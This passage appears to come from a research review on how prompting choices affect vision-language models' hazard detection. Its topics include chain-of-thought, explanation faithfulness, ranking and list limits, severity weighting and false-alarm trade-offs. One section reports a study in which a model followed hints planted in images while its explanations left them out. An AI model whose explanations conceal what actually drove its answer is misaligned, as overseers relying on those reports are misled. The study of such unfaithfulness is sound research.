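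In all three cases, though, the model rejected a true statement, whereas the rates in the table count false statements that it accepted. The cases also weren't typical of Qwen, which accepted slightly more true statements in English when it reasoned first (93%) than when it answered first (91%). The biryani case is also debatable, because the model's objection concerns a claim about cooking that can't be checked from the picture.

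### Tasks that reasoning helps

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, compared direct answers with chain-of-thought on 12 kinds of task. Their 14 ordinary models included GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-VL, which are now old. The average effect depended on the task:

| Task | Change with chain-of-thought, in points |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | +6.1 |
| Questions about several images | +4.9 |
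| Science | +2.9 |
| Questions that need outside knowledge | −3.3 |
| Locating an object in the picture | −4.6 |
| Counting objects | −4.8 |

In mathematics and science problems, the model does most of its reasoning in text after it has read the diagram. Counting and locating objects depend on the picture throughout, and the extra reasoning steps may only distract the model. On logic puzzles and algorithmic problems, the extra steps tended to help larger models and hurt smaller ones.

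Jin and colleagues also divided long chains of reasoning into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 mark where the model expressed doubt. Doubts about the argument were most common in the middle. Doubts about the picture, such as "Let me double-check the image", became steadily rarer as the reasoning went on. When the researchers hid essential parts of the pictures, the models expressed more doubt of both kinds but still seldom declined to answer. Given a photograph in which a tarpaulin covers the footing, a model may therefore discuss the tarpaulin at length and still give a verdict.

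The length of the reasoning can also affect accuracy. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, interrupted three VLMs trained for long reasoning at punctuation marks and made them answer at once. Accuracy rose early in the reasoning and then levelled off. On two benchmarks that depend heavily on the picture, it ended more than 2 points below its peak. One model, Vision-R1, made 55% of its mistakes by misreading the picture and 33% through faulty logic. In many of the misread cases, it would have been right had it stopped earlier. That count includes some lucky guesses, because the researchers included a case if any of several stopping points gave the right answer.

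### Scattered attention

Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim*, looked inside the models for a cause. They used 1,450 questions about writing in photographs, for which they knew where the relevant writing was, and measured

focus = average attention per token in the relevant region / average attention per token in the whole image

A value of 3 means that the model attends three times as strongly to the relevant region as to an average part of the picture. Focus was higher for questions that the models answered correctly. Both focus and accuracy were lowest with a prompt to reason step by step, higher with a prompt for a direct answer, and highest with a prompt that guided the model to the relevant region. In many failures, the model described the scene correctly but concentrated on parts of it that were irrelevant to the question.

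Peng and colleagues measured attention at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, so the scattering they found must come from the request to reason and not from the reasoning itself. The scattering may get worse as the model writes, but this measurement can't show whether it does.

The region-guided result is encouraging for prompts that ask for evidence, but it is harder to apply to an open search for hazards. A question about a shop sign concerns one part of the picture, whereas a hazard search has to cover all of it, and an inspector can't direct the model to a hazard they haven't found. Directing the model's attention makes more sense for a single criterion, for example by asking about the ground under each foot of the scaffold.

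### Answers that follow the written sentence

*Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how reasoning goes wrong. Zhang asked 15 open models and six leading commercial ones about position, such as which of two objects is in front. When prompted with "Let's think step by step", six of the eight open models in the main comparison became less accurate, by 1.4 to 9.2 points. Much of that drop came from one artificial set of overlapping shapes. With that set excluded, three models lost accuracy and one gained.

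To rule out length as the cause, Zhang replaced the reasoning with an equally long text about the history of paper making. Once the format was right, accuracy stayed within 2.3 points of a direct answer. Giving the model the image again after its reasoning recovered less than one point, so the drop in accuracy evidently came from what the model had written.

A test with mirrored photographs makes this clearer. If a chair is to the left of a table, mirroring the photograph puts it on the right, so the correct answer flips. Zhang kept the model's reasoning about the original photograph, removed its conclusion, and asked for an answer with either the original or the mirrored version. The image effect is

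effect = P(original answer | original image) − P(original answer | changed image)

where the original answer is the one that is correct for the original image. In points, an effect of 100 means that the answer follows the image, and 0 means that the model ignores it. The commercial models took a harder test, in which the changed image swaps which of two shapes is in front.

| Model and test | Image effect, direct answer | Image effect, own reasoning kept |
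|---|---|---|
| Seven open models, mirrored photographs (mean) | 69.6 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, overlapping shapes | 93.3 | 92.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, overlapping shapes | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, overlapping shapes | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, overlapping shapes | 62.0 | 1.3 |
| HY4, overlapping shapes | 18.0 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, overlapping shapes | 14.0 | 2.7 |

Once an open model had written where the objects were, it based its answer on that sentence and made almost no use of the picture. In 125 cases, the sentence was false for the original photograph, and the model never used the picture to correct it.

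Whether reasoning helps therefore depends mostly on whether the model writes more accurately than it answers. Zhang expresses the change in accuracy as

change = (W − D) + M

W is how often the written relation is right, D is how often the direct answer is right, and M is the effect of answers that don't match the written relation. Qwen2.5-VL-3B compared distances correctly in 79.3% of photographs when it answered directly, but its written relations were right in 71.5%. Its accuracy fell by 8.0 points when it wrote the relation, close to the 7.8-point drop that W − D predicts. On a set of artificial scenes, InternVL3.5-38B's written relations were right more often than its direct answers, and its accuracy rose by 11.6 points when it wrote them.

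The second term matters when the question reverses the sentence. After writing a true sentence such as "F is in front of K", the open models got 2.4% of restatements wrong, compared with 29.5% of questions like "Is K behind F?" A prompt that asks for a description in one form and a verdict in another makes this mistake more likely.

Telling the models to look at the picture first did not solve the problem. Zhang tried two such prompts on seven open models. Average accuracy was 4.2 and 4.5 points lower than with direct answers on artificial scenes, and 2.1 and 4.4 points lower on photographs. The models wrote more about the picture before answering, and some of what they wrote was false.

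The six commercial models received a similar prompt to describe what mattered for the question and then reason. None did significantly worse, and three also kept checking the image, as the table shows. Zhang turned reasoning off only for the other three, which stuck to their text, so the difference may come from that setting rather than from the models. Claude Opus 5.5 was much better at noticing a changed image than at correcting its own mistakes. In the 17 cases where the relation it wrote was false from the start, it usually kept the false answer for the original image.

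Tian and colleagues blame fading attention to the image and report that giving the model the image again at intervals raised accuracy by about 1.5 points. Zhang found almost no benefit from this. Both results could be right, since Zhang's models wrote at most 512 tokens, while Tian and colleagues studied models trained for much longer reasoning, where the image has more time to lose its influence.

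### From general pictures to hazards

The results above come from tasks involving daggers, shop signs and overlapping shapes, which are very different from building sites. Ng and colleagues point out that step-by-step methods for VLMs usually aim at general visual understanding, whereas judging a hazard also requires applying a safety rule. These results can help identify where to expect trouble, but they can't be used to predict how many hazards a model will miss.

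The general results suggest that reasoning should help a model infer that a cable in a puddle could give someone a shock, but may make it worse at seeing where the cable runs. I therefore expect reasoning to do the most harm when the danger depends on position, for example on whether a worker is standing behind an excavator or well to one side. If the model wrongly writes "well to one side", it will probably go on to answer "safe".

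There is little direct evidence on hazards, and it is mixed. In CompliVision, asking for an explanation improved results with a simple prompt but not with the best one. When Chakraborty and colleagues had models write a scene graph before giving a verdict, several models found more hazards but also raised many more false alarms. Brief reasoning before acting made almost no difference to the household robots described earlier.

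For a small open model, these results favour asking for a direct verdict on each criterion first and the evidence afterwards. For a leading model that reasons without being asked, the order of the visible text probably matters much less. Testing both orders on the same photographs takes little work, and it would show which works better for a particular model and site more reliably than any of these studies.

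### Whether an explanation gives the model's real grounds

Suppose the scaffold carries a green tag that says it has passed inspection. The model answers "safe" and explains that the bracing looks complete. If it would have answered "unsafe" without the tag, then the tag decided the answer and the explanation left it out. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports what produced the answer. Zhou notes that nobody has established whether the language part of these models drives the reasoning in hazard detection or only puts the result into words.

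Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, tested this by planting misleading hints. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B for the colour of a polygon in artificial scenes and kept 50 scenes where it answered correctly without hints. They then added marks to the image that suggested a wrong answer. In a second version, they also added a sentence suggesting the same wrong answer.

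| | Marks only | Marks and sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the endorsed wrong answer | 44 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| Did so without mentioning any hint | 40 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

When the model was given both hints, its explanations looked far more candid, but it was wrong more often. Of the 49 explanations for wrong answers, 35 mentioned only the sentence, 3 only the marks, 5 both and 6 neither. The marks alone had misled the model in 44 scenes, but most of these explanations would have led a reader to suspect the sentence.

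This result comes from one small model on artificial scenes and doesn't prove that the model concealed anything. The researchers didn't check whether the model could identify the marks when asked, so it may have responded to them without being able to describe them. When both hints were present, the sentence may also have accounted for most of the effect in some scenes.

Asking models to give visual evidence and acknowledge any hints before answering made their explanations fuller but did not improve their answers. On 40 matched scenes, the number of wrong answers that mentioned no hint fell from 6 to 0, but the total number of wrong answers stayed at 39. The endorsed error became more common in seven of the 12 combinations of model and task, less common in three and stayed the same in two.

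An inspector needs an explanation that is right about the photograph, but Zhang's results show that an explanation can be faithful to the model's reasoning and still be wrong about the photograph. When an open model writes a false relation between objects and answers from it, the sentence is its real reason for the answer, because changing the sentence changes the answer. But the sentence is a poor record of what the model took from the picture. In three models, Zhang could read the correct order of the objects from the internal numbers with 88–93% balanced accuracy at the point where the model was writing about their order.

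### Explanations for a person who checks the report

An explanation can help a human checker even if it reveals nothing about how the model works, because it can point to visible evidence that the checker can verify without trusting the model. An inspector can confirm or reject "the left foot rests on a cracked paving slab" in a few seconds, but would have to search the whole base of the scaffold to check "unstable footing".

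Yu and colleagues used a procedure of this kind to draft labels for their benchmark. GPT-4o had to describe the scene without judging it, propose hazards, and then check each one by naming the object or condition that supported it, giving a plausible consequence, and stating whether the risk was direct or speculative. The check was meant to avoid treating every cable or cluttered shelf as a hazard, and people audited the results. The same three details would make a good version of part E, although the researchers didn't measure how many false alarms the check removed.

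Explanations can help an inspector check only the hazards that are in the report. With the list of energy categories described earlier, the models found about 5 of the 7.5 hazards in an average photograph. If good explanations allowed the inspector to reject every false alarm, precision would rise to 1, but recall would stay the same because the other 2.5 hazards would still be missing from the report.

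Those missed hazards are why a person should stay involved. In the simulated homes of Yao and colleagues, the models mostly reported obvious dangers such as tripping hazards, and were especially weak on falling objects and dangers to children. An inspector could search the photograph for such hazards before reading the model's report, so that its explanations don't influence where the inspector looks.

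Explanations might also make a checker worse at spotting errors. A fluent account of how a gas cylinder could explode may persuade a tired inspector that the blurred shape by the wall is a gas cylinder. Research on VLMs for hazard detection has mostly scored the model's report alone, so it offers little evidence on whether this risk outweighs the time saved.

A suitable experiment would give all inspectors the same hazard lists but show explanations to only a randomly chosen half of the inspectors. The lists would include some known false alarms and leave out some known hazards. The researchers would count the false alarms each group kept, the real hazards it deleted and the missing hazards it added. Explanations could well lower the last count, since inspectors reading them would have less time to study the photograph.

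## Asking for a ranking

Part R of the scaffold prompt is an instruction to rank the hazards from most to least dangerous. The ranking helps an inspector who has time for only a few repairs before work starts, but it doesn't make the list longer. If a model reports the missing guardrail, the cable and the missing hard hat, sorting them won't add the loose bricks or the broken slab, so recall stays at 0.60.

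A ranking request can recover a missed hazard only if comparing the items makes the model examine the picture again. To decide whether the cable is worse than the open edge, a model might check who is working near each of them and notice the bricks it had missed. The request could also make the model omit minor hazards by implying that they aren't worth listing. An experiment that adds only a ranking request to a hazard prompt could show which effect is larger, but no one seems to have run one.

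Evidence from text tasks suggests that reviewing a finished list rarely recovers missing items. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". Across Qwen2.5 models of increasing size, F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.77 when they judged one word at a time, and from 0.26 to 0.48 when they had to list all the matching words. In a separate test, models reviewed answer lists with planted errors. After subtracting false alarms on correct lists, they detected 30% of the items that didn't belong but only 9% of the omissions, which was not distinguishable from chance.

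The models in these tests mostly answered without reasoning first. When GPT-5.1 could reason, the gap between judging and listing almost disappeared on the word lists. Hazards are harder than word lists because no short rule defines them and a photograph doesn't come with a list of candidates.

A model asked to list the worst hazard first has to choose it before writing down any of the others. Asking for a complete unsorted list and then a sorted copy avoids this, and it lets a program check that the copy includes every hazard.

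### Limits on the length of the list

Many ranking requests include a limit, as in "Name the three most dangerous hazards." If a photograph contains n hazards and the model may name only k, then

recall ≤ k / n, whenever k is smaller than n

If an image contains five hazards and the model may report only three, its recall cannot exceed 60%. The building-site photographs used by Chaudhary and colleagues contained 7.5 hazards on average. At that number, a limit of three would cap recall at 40%, about half of what their models reached with the fullest prompt.

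F1 can hide the loss. A model that names only the guardrail, the bricks and the broken slab has a precision of 1 and an F1 of 0.75. The earlier answer with the imaginary gas cylinder has a lower F1, 0.67, although both answers miss two hazards.

A limit may do harm even when it exceeds the number of hazards. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) had eight open models extract items, such as the requests in an email or the products on a receipt, from 558 documents. The table covers documents with fewer items than the number in the instructions, which was 3 or 5.

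| Number in the instructions | Lists with too many entries | True items left out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 17.0% |
| Maximum, in the output schema | 35.7% | 20.9% |
| "Up to k", in the prompt | 42.7% | 20.0% |
| "Exactly k", in the prompt | 50.9% | 21.6% |
| Minimum, in the output schema | 55.4% | 18.2% |
| Minimum, enforced by software | 90.1% | 8.6% |

The maximum was high enough to include every true item, but the models omitted more of them than when the prompt gave no number. For Qwen3.5-27B, the share of omitted items rose from 5.2% to 9.5%. The number seems to have acted partly as a hint about how long the list should be.

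Specifying a number can also make a list too long. When one email contained a single request but the schema required at least three, Qwen3.5-9B returned the request, a sentence that asked for nothing, and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan". Asking for "the three worst hazards" in a photograph with only one could produce two weak reports. With "Return the top k requests", one of the "exactly k" wordings, 44.2% of lists had too many entries. Barali and Paudel didn't test images or closed models, so the size of these effects in hazard reports is unknown.

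Some prompts impose a limit without giving a number. In one of Sahraoui's pipelines, a model describes a building site and selects possible accidents from 43 categories. Another prompt then keeps only those with the highest risk and visual relevance. This step could easily drop the broken slab under the scaffold because it is small and partly hidden, even though it could bring the scaffold down.

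### A benchmark that asks for one to three hazards

Yu and colleagues' indoor benchmark, TSHA, includes open questions on 400 generated videos and 307 panoramas. For each video or panorama, the model should list one to three hazards, each with its likely consequence. The limit of three fits poorly with the stated aim that models identify as many hazards as possible, because the scenes contain several at once.

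A judge model scores each answer on three scales, which combine as

score = 0.7 × accuracy + 0.2 × conciseness + 0.1 × coherence

An answer loses accuracy points if it misses a major hazard, invents one, or gives the wrong consequence. The rubric sets no fixed deduction for each omission and doesn't mention omitted minor hazards, and a low score could come from two missed hazards or from two invented ones. The accuracy score therefore can't be converted into recall.

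Conciseness and coherence can also outweigh accuracy in the overall score. MiMo-RL, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 72.0 for accuracy, against 69.1 for InternVL2-26B, but it scored much lower on the other two scales, so its overall score was 68.9, against 72.1 for InternVL2. The accuracy column is more useful to an inspector who mainly wants to avoid misses. Yu and colleagues didn't compare the limit of three with a longer or unlimited list.

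### Giving grave hazards more weight

Plain recall counts a missing hard hat and a missing guardrail equally. Severity-weighted recall gives each hazard a weight w that increases with the harm it could do:

weighted recall = sum of w over the hazards reported / sum of w over all hazards present

*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of medical advice, uses weights of 1, 8 and 24 for mild, moderate and severe harm. If the scaffold expert rates the guardrail and the bricks as severe, the footing and the cable as moderate, and the hard hat as mild, the weights add up to 24 + 24 + 8 + 8 + 1 = 65. The table compares three answers that each name three of the five hazards, and adds a column with flatter weights of 1, 2 and 3.

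| Hazards reported | Plain recall | Weighted recall (1, 8, 24) | Weighted recall (1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail, bricks, footing | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Guardrail, cable, hard hat | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Footing, cable, hard hat | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.45 |

A short list can score well if it includes the most serious hazards. With the steeper weights, a list of only the guardrail and the bricks scores 48/65, or 0.74. This is the best argument for limiting the length of a ranking, but it holds only if the model chooses the right items and the weights are reasonable. *First, do NOHARM* chose its weights by searching for values that kept rankings stable, so they don't measure how much worse a severe injury is than a mild one.

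A weighted average can still hide a fatal miss. A model that finds every hazard except the missing guardrail scores 41/65, or 0.63, which looks respectable. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) proposes a harsher rule. In its example, a car's software detects five of nine objects with no false alarms, for a recall of 56% and a precision of 100%. The safety score is zero because one of the missed objects is a cyclist whom the car could kill.

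Scoring the serious cases separately can change which system looks best. *EarlyDx* (2026) compares models that propose diagnoses for emergency patients. The model with the highest overall F1 had a recall of 54% on six time-critical conditions, such as heart attack and sepsis, compared with 78% for a clinician. The clinician raised many more false alarms, with a precision of 44% compared with the model's 78%.

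### How well models judge severity

The quality of a ranking limited to a set number of hazards depends on how well the model judges severity. *BD-HazardVLM* tests this judgement on its 500 road scenes from Bangladesh by asking the model to rate the danger as low, medium or high.

| Model | Severity ratings correct | High-severity cases caught, out of 58 |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 61.2% | 0 |
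| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.8% | 3 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.6 | 49.8% | 13 |

The model with the best overall accuracy caught none of the high-severity cases. InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL rated most scenes as medium, which is often right but doesn't help much with ranking. If a model rates all five scaffold hazards as medium, it can't justify ranking the guardrail above the hard hat, and a limit of three would cut the list more or less at random. MiniCPM caught more of the high-severity cases partly because it answered "high" too often.

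The models also had to name the primary hazard in each scene, which amounts to ranking the hazards and reporting only the first. Qwen2.5-VL chose rickshaws and similar vehicles in 426 of the 500 images, but that was correct in only 205. All three models were right less than 40% of the time, so a program that always answered "rickshaw" would have done better, at 41%. One image was labeled as showing a pedestrian in immediate danger, but the models focused on a rickshaw and rated the scene as medium. They may tend to pick the most conspicuous object rather than the most dangerous one.

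Small models also did badly at detecting the highest danger level in Rudas and Kuzmenko's robot pictures. Without extra training, InternVL3.5-4B found 2.6% of the high-danger scenes and SmolVLM2 found 1.6%, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B found 39.5%. Larger models may do much better, but neither study tested any.

*HomeSafe-Bench* found the opposite bias. Its models rated the danger in videos of household robots from L1 (an injury that needs no professional care) to L4 (a threat to life). They tended to overrate it, especially the smallest models, although some mid-sized models underrated it. InternVL3.5-8B came closest to the correct levels. The prompt may explain part of the overrating, because it required L4 for any fire or electrical hazard that threatened property, whereas the annotation criteria rated property damage by cost alone.

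Overrating hazards does less damage to a ranking than to an alarm. If a model rates every hazard one level too high, the order stays the same except at the top of the scale. There, a hazard that could break a leg (L3) and one that would probably kill someone (L4) both end up at L4, so an inspector couldn't tell which is worse.

Models seem to rank hazards more easily when the hazards are already described in text. For *CAPSafe* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 separately scored the severity of written hazard causes from 1 to 10. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 means the same order. In a check of 30 pairs, people agreed with the models about which hazard was worse on 93.3% of them. The two hazards in each pair came from different severity levels, so the check left out the pairs that were hardest to order. These models are also far larger than the ones that did badly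 on road scenes, so comparing their results can't show how much of the difficulty comes from interpreting the image.

Defining the levels in the prompt may not be enough to make a model follow them. *Pothole Risk Assessment with Geometrically Grounded Vision Language Models* (2026) describes an ablation in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the risk from potholes in 300 cases. Adding a written rubric lowered the share of high or critical ratings from 56.7% to 42.0%, but the share of ratings that followed the rubric rose only from 44.7% to 46.7%. When the prompt also included an assessment of each pothole, with its severity class, size and position, 99.0% of ratings followed the rubric. The model could apply the rules once it had the facts, but it couldn't reliably get them from the image. The reference ratings came from the same pipeline, so these figures measure consistency with the rubric, not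 correctness.

### A ranking inside a chain of filters

*Towards a Multi-Agent Vision-Language System for Zero-Shot Novel Hazardous Object Detection* (Shriram, Perisetla and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a ranking as one step in a longer process. The system examines 200 short driving clips with unusual hazards, such as a cat crossing the road. It uses two VLMs, OmniVLM and ViLA, along with GPT-4o-mini, which works only with text here, and CLIP, which scores how well a piece of an image matches a description.

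| Step | What happens | How a real hazard can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe | OmniVLM lists the hazards in each of 25 frames from a ten-second clip | It doesn't mention the cat in any frame |
| 2. Rank | GPT-4o-mini reads the 25 descriptions and lists the hazards from most to least hazardous | It doesn't consider the cat hazardous enough to list |
| 3. List objects | Separately, ViLA names the objects on the road 20 times, and GPT-4o-mini picks the best list | The chosen list leaves out the cat, even if other lists include it |
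| 4. Cross-check | GPT-4o-mini keeps the objects that appear in both the ranking and the object list | One list lacks the cat, or GPT-4o-mini fails to match "cat" with "small animal" |
| 5. Select | GPT-4o-mini picks out anomalies such as animals, pedestrians and debris, which form the final set | The hazard is an ordinary object, such as a speeding van |
| 6. Locate | CLIP matches the descriptions to image crops around the marked objects | The crop is too small |

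In step 6, the system ignores any crop narrower or shorter than 175 pixels, or with an area of 35,000 pixels or less. A square crop must therefore measure at least 188 pixels on each side, which excludes many distant animals and most small debris.

The cross-check removes hazards that appear in the ranking but not in the object list, but it also removes real hazards that either list omits. If each list includes the cat with probability 0.8, and their errors are independent, both include it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Combining all 20 of ViLA's lists, instead of choosing one, would probably lose fewer hazards.

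Shriram and colleagues compared the final descriptions with human ones by cosine similarity, a measure of how close two texts are in meaning. The average was 0.3922, far below the 0.80 they define as a successful detection. They don't report recall or the share of clips that reached 0.80. Some clips produced no output, which lowered the average. The researchers attribute this to hazards the VLMs failed to detect, hazards GPT-4o-mini didn't consider serious enough, and crops that were too small.

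Some of these omissions were deliberate. In one clip, the car passes an exit ramp with a small piece of debris on it. The system ignores the debris as irrelevant to the driver, but the benchmark lowers its score for this.

The researchers calculated the average in two ways, once from all the descriptions of a clip and once from only the best and worst. Both gave exactly 0.3922. The two methods always agree when a clip has at most two descriptions, so the final sets of descriptions were probably very small.

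Shriram and colleagues say that ranking helped refine the output, but they didn't test a version without it. Their results couldn't have shown a benefit from the order itself, because no step cuts the list at a certain rank and the similarity scores ignore order. Testing an unranked version would only require removing the words "from most hazardous to least hazardous" from the prompt in step 2.

### The order in which a model reads the items

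When a model ranks a list given as text, the list's original order can affect the ranking. Most of the evidence comes from search engines and shopping recommendations. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) reports that models rank search results worse when the relevant passage isn't at the start of the input. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026), changing the order of the candidates could reverse a model's preference between two of them.

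The same could happen in step 2 of the driving pipeline, where GPT-4o-mini receives 25 descriptions at once. If the descriptions follow the order of the frames, an animal that runs into the road at the end of the clip appears only in the last few. No study seems to have measured order effects in hazard lists.

*Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2025) describes a simple test that would work for hazards as well. The user shuffles the list several times, has the model rank each version, and compares the rankings with Kendall's tau:

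τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, and D is the number that they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means the rankings are identical. Suppose the model ranks the scaffold hazards twice:

| Place | Original list | Shuffled list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guardrail | Guardrail |
| 2 | Bricks | Footing |
| 3 | Footing | Cable |
| 4 | Cable | Bricks |
| 5 | Hard hat | Hard hat |

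The rankings disagree on two of the ten pairs, bricks with footing and bricks with cable, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. If each report were limited to three hazards, only the first would include the bricks.

The usual remedy is to combine rankings from several input orders. Averaging the places in this example puts the bricks third, behind the guardrail and the footing, so they would stay in a list of three. An unstable order does much less harm if the report has no limit on the number of hazards, because bricks that fall from second place to fourth still appear.

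## False alarms and refusals from cautious prompts

Some prompt writers try to get a longer list of hazards by stressing the stakes, for example with "Lives depend on this inspection. If in doubt, report it." Adding these sentences to the scaffold prompt might get the model to report the broken slab, but it might also report a coil of rope and a harmless shadow, because the sentences don't explain what makes a footing unsafe. They probably lower the model's criterion, so that it needs less evidence before it writes "hazard", while d′ stays about the same. A list of criteria can raise precision and recall together, as it did in the experiment with the energy categories.

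### When a false alarm is worth its cost

Suppose the model gives a probability p that a blurred shape by the wall is a gas cylinder. If it reports the cylinder and is wrong, someone wastes time on a false alarm, at a cost of C_FA. If it says nothing and the cylinder is real, the miss costs C_M. With the cost of a correct decision set to zero, the expected costs are

cost of reporting = (1 − p) × C_FA

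cost of silence = p × C_M

Reporting is cheaper when p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_FA, which rearranges to

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

If a false alarm takes an inspector two minutes to check and a miss is 100 times as bad, the threshold for reporting is 1/101, or about 1%. The model should then report the shape even if it is probably a bucket. If every alarm instead stops work for an hour, a false alarm is 30 times as bad as before and the threshold rises to 30/130, or 23%.

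An instruction such as "if in doubt, report it" lowers the model's threshold for reporting by an unknown amount. A user could write "report anything with at least a 5% chance of being a hazard", but this works only if the model's probabilities are roughly right.

Each false alarm also does more harm when there are many of them. Zhou warns that constant alerts about routine work cause alarm fatigue and lead operators to disable the warnings. The system's high recall then no longer helps, because operators don't receive its alerts.

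### Rare hazards

Most photographs from a well-run site show no serious hazard. If 20 of 1,000 photographs (2%) show one, a model with a recall of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10 will flag 18 of the 20 hazardous photographs and 98 of the 980 harmless ones. Only 18 of its 116 alerts are correct, a precision of about 16%. On a test set in which half of the photographs are hazardous, the same model would have a precision of 90%.

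Now suppose that a more cautious prompt raises recall to 0.95 and leaves d′ unchanged. The false-alarm rate must then rise to about 0.18.

| | Original prompt | More cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous photographs flagged, out of 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Harmless photographs flagged, out of 980 | 98 | 176 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 16% | 10% |

The cautious prompt finds one more hazard than the original prompt but raises 78 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss is more than 78 times as bad as a false alarm. The original prompt is better than no system if a miss is more than about 5 times (98/18) as bad as a false alarm. A user who looks only at the cautious prompt's overall precision of 10% would underestimate how many false alarms it adds to find one more hazard, since only one of the 79 additional alerts is right.

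### Emergencies and their harmless doubles

In October 2023, firefighters in New York and Seoul answered calls about fires that turned out to be fireplace videos on television screens. Choi, Lee and Song (2025), in *Better Safe Than Sorry?*, tested whether VLMs make the same kind of mistake. They generated 100 pairs of pictures, each pairing an emergency with a similar but safe scene, such as a person who needs resuscitation and a training session with a mannequin. Three people had to agree on every picture. They then asked 17 models, "Does the situation in this image appear dangerous or safe?"

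The models labeled 70% to 100% of the emergencies dangerous, but also 31% to 96% of the safe scenes. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published counts. A negative c means the model has a bias toward labeling scenes dangerous.

| Model | Emergencies flagged, out of 100 | Safe scenes flagged, out of 100 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98 | 54 | 2.0 | −1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97 | 54 | 1.8 | −1.0 |
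| Claude 4 Sonnet | 91 | 66 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 90 | 48 | 1.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 89 | 62 | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 80 | 31 | 1.3 | −0.2 |

(The paper's text gives false-alarm rates of 38% to 42% for the three commercial models, but these don't fit the precision it reports for them.)

Qwen2.5-VL-72B caught ten more emergencies than InternVL3-8B because it answered "dangerous" more often. The two models were equally good at telling emergencies from safe scenes.

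In 88% to 98% of each model's false alarms, the model had correctly recognised what was in the picture but exaggerated the risk. For example, LLaVA-Next-7B responded to a picture of a farmer harvesting carrots by warning that the soil might collapse and bury him. All 17 models classified the same seven safe scenes as dangerous.

These rates are higher than an inspector should expect from ordinary photographs, because the researchers designed every safe picture to look like an emergency. The models are also from 2025 or earlier. But on 25 pairs of real photographs, four of the models had a precision between 0.57 and 0.68, about the same as on the generated pictures.

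Qwen2.5-VL-32B and InternVL3-8B over-reacted in the table above, but they did the opposite on the nearly identical pictures from Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues. There they missed many of the dangers, and each called only 8 of the 60 safe pictures unsafe. Gemma-3-12B missed fewer dangers but raised 22 false alarms. The nearly identical pictures hide a small danger in an everyday request, whereas the emergency pictures are dramatic even when they are safe. A model's criterion therefore varies with the kind of picture, so a user can't measure it once and correct for it.

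### Asking for fewer alarms

Choi and colleagues also tried the opposite of a prompt that stresses danger. They told four models to "Choose Dangerous only if there is a clear and immediate risk requiring action" and to answer "safe" otherwise. Precision rose and recall fell in all four. The researchers conclude that rewording alone can't solve the problem without causing models to miss more emergencies. One alternative wording is weak evidence for such a general claim, but a shift in the models' criterion for answering "dangerous" would produce this result.

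They then tested whether a better threshold would help, by varying the threshold on the probability that a model gave to "dangerous" instead of using its written answer. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen emergency gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen safe scene. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 0.50, which is no better than guessing, and InternVL3-8B and Phi-3.5-vision both scored about 0.73.

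Figures in the supplement to *Better Safe Than Sorry?* imply that InternVL3-8B and Phi-3.5-vision had more misses than false alarms at the cut-off with the best F1, although the supplement says false alarms still dominate there. InternVL3-8B had a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.63, which means about 18 false alarms and 37 misses. Phi-3.5-vision had about 24 false alarms and 29 misses. Moving the threshold removed the excess of false alarms but led to missed emergencies.

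InternVL3-8B's written answers reached an F1 of 0.76, but no cut-off on its probabilities scored above 0.70. If the written answers had followed the probabilities, one of the cut-offs would have matched their score. The probabilities in this test probably measure something other than what decides the written answer, so they can't show how much calibration would help. Choosing the cut-off with the best F1 also doesn't account for how much worse a missed hazard is than a false alarm. An inspector who considers a miss 100 times worse would choose a much lower cut-off and accept the extra false alarms.

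### A label for the odd but harmless

A mannequin in a safety vest, sitting on the top platform of a scaffold, is strange but harmless. A model that may answer only "safe" or "dangerous" cannot report that the mannequin is strange, and might choose "dangerous". In *Hazard or Anomaly?*, Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues (2026) gave models a separate "anomaly" label for such cases. They define a hazard as something that would realistically cause immediate harm to people or serious danger to property under normal interaction, and an anomaly as something that clearly violates expectations for the place. A scene can be a hazard, an anomaly, both or neither.

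They labelled 610 generated images this way and tested six models with three prompts. The first gave the definitions and asked for both labels. The second added four solved examples, one from each class. The third split the task into steps, beginning with a search for anything that could cause immediate harm. The table averages the results for hazards over the six models. The false-alarm rates are calculated on the basis that half of the test images contained a hazard.

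| Prompt | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions only | 0.93 | 0.67 | about 0.45 |
| Definitions and four examples | 0.85 | 0.79 | about 0.23 |
| Step by step, harm first | 0.98 | 0.67 | about 0.49 |

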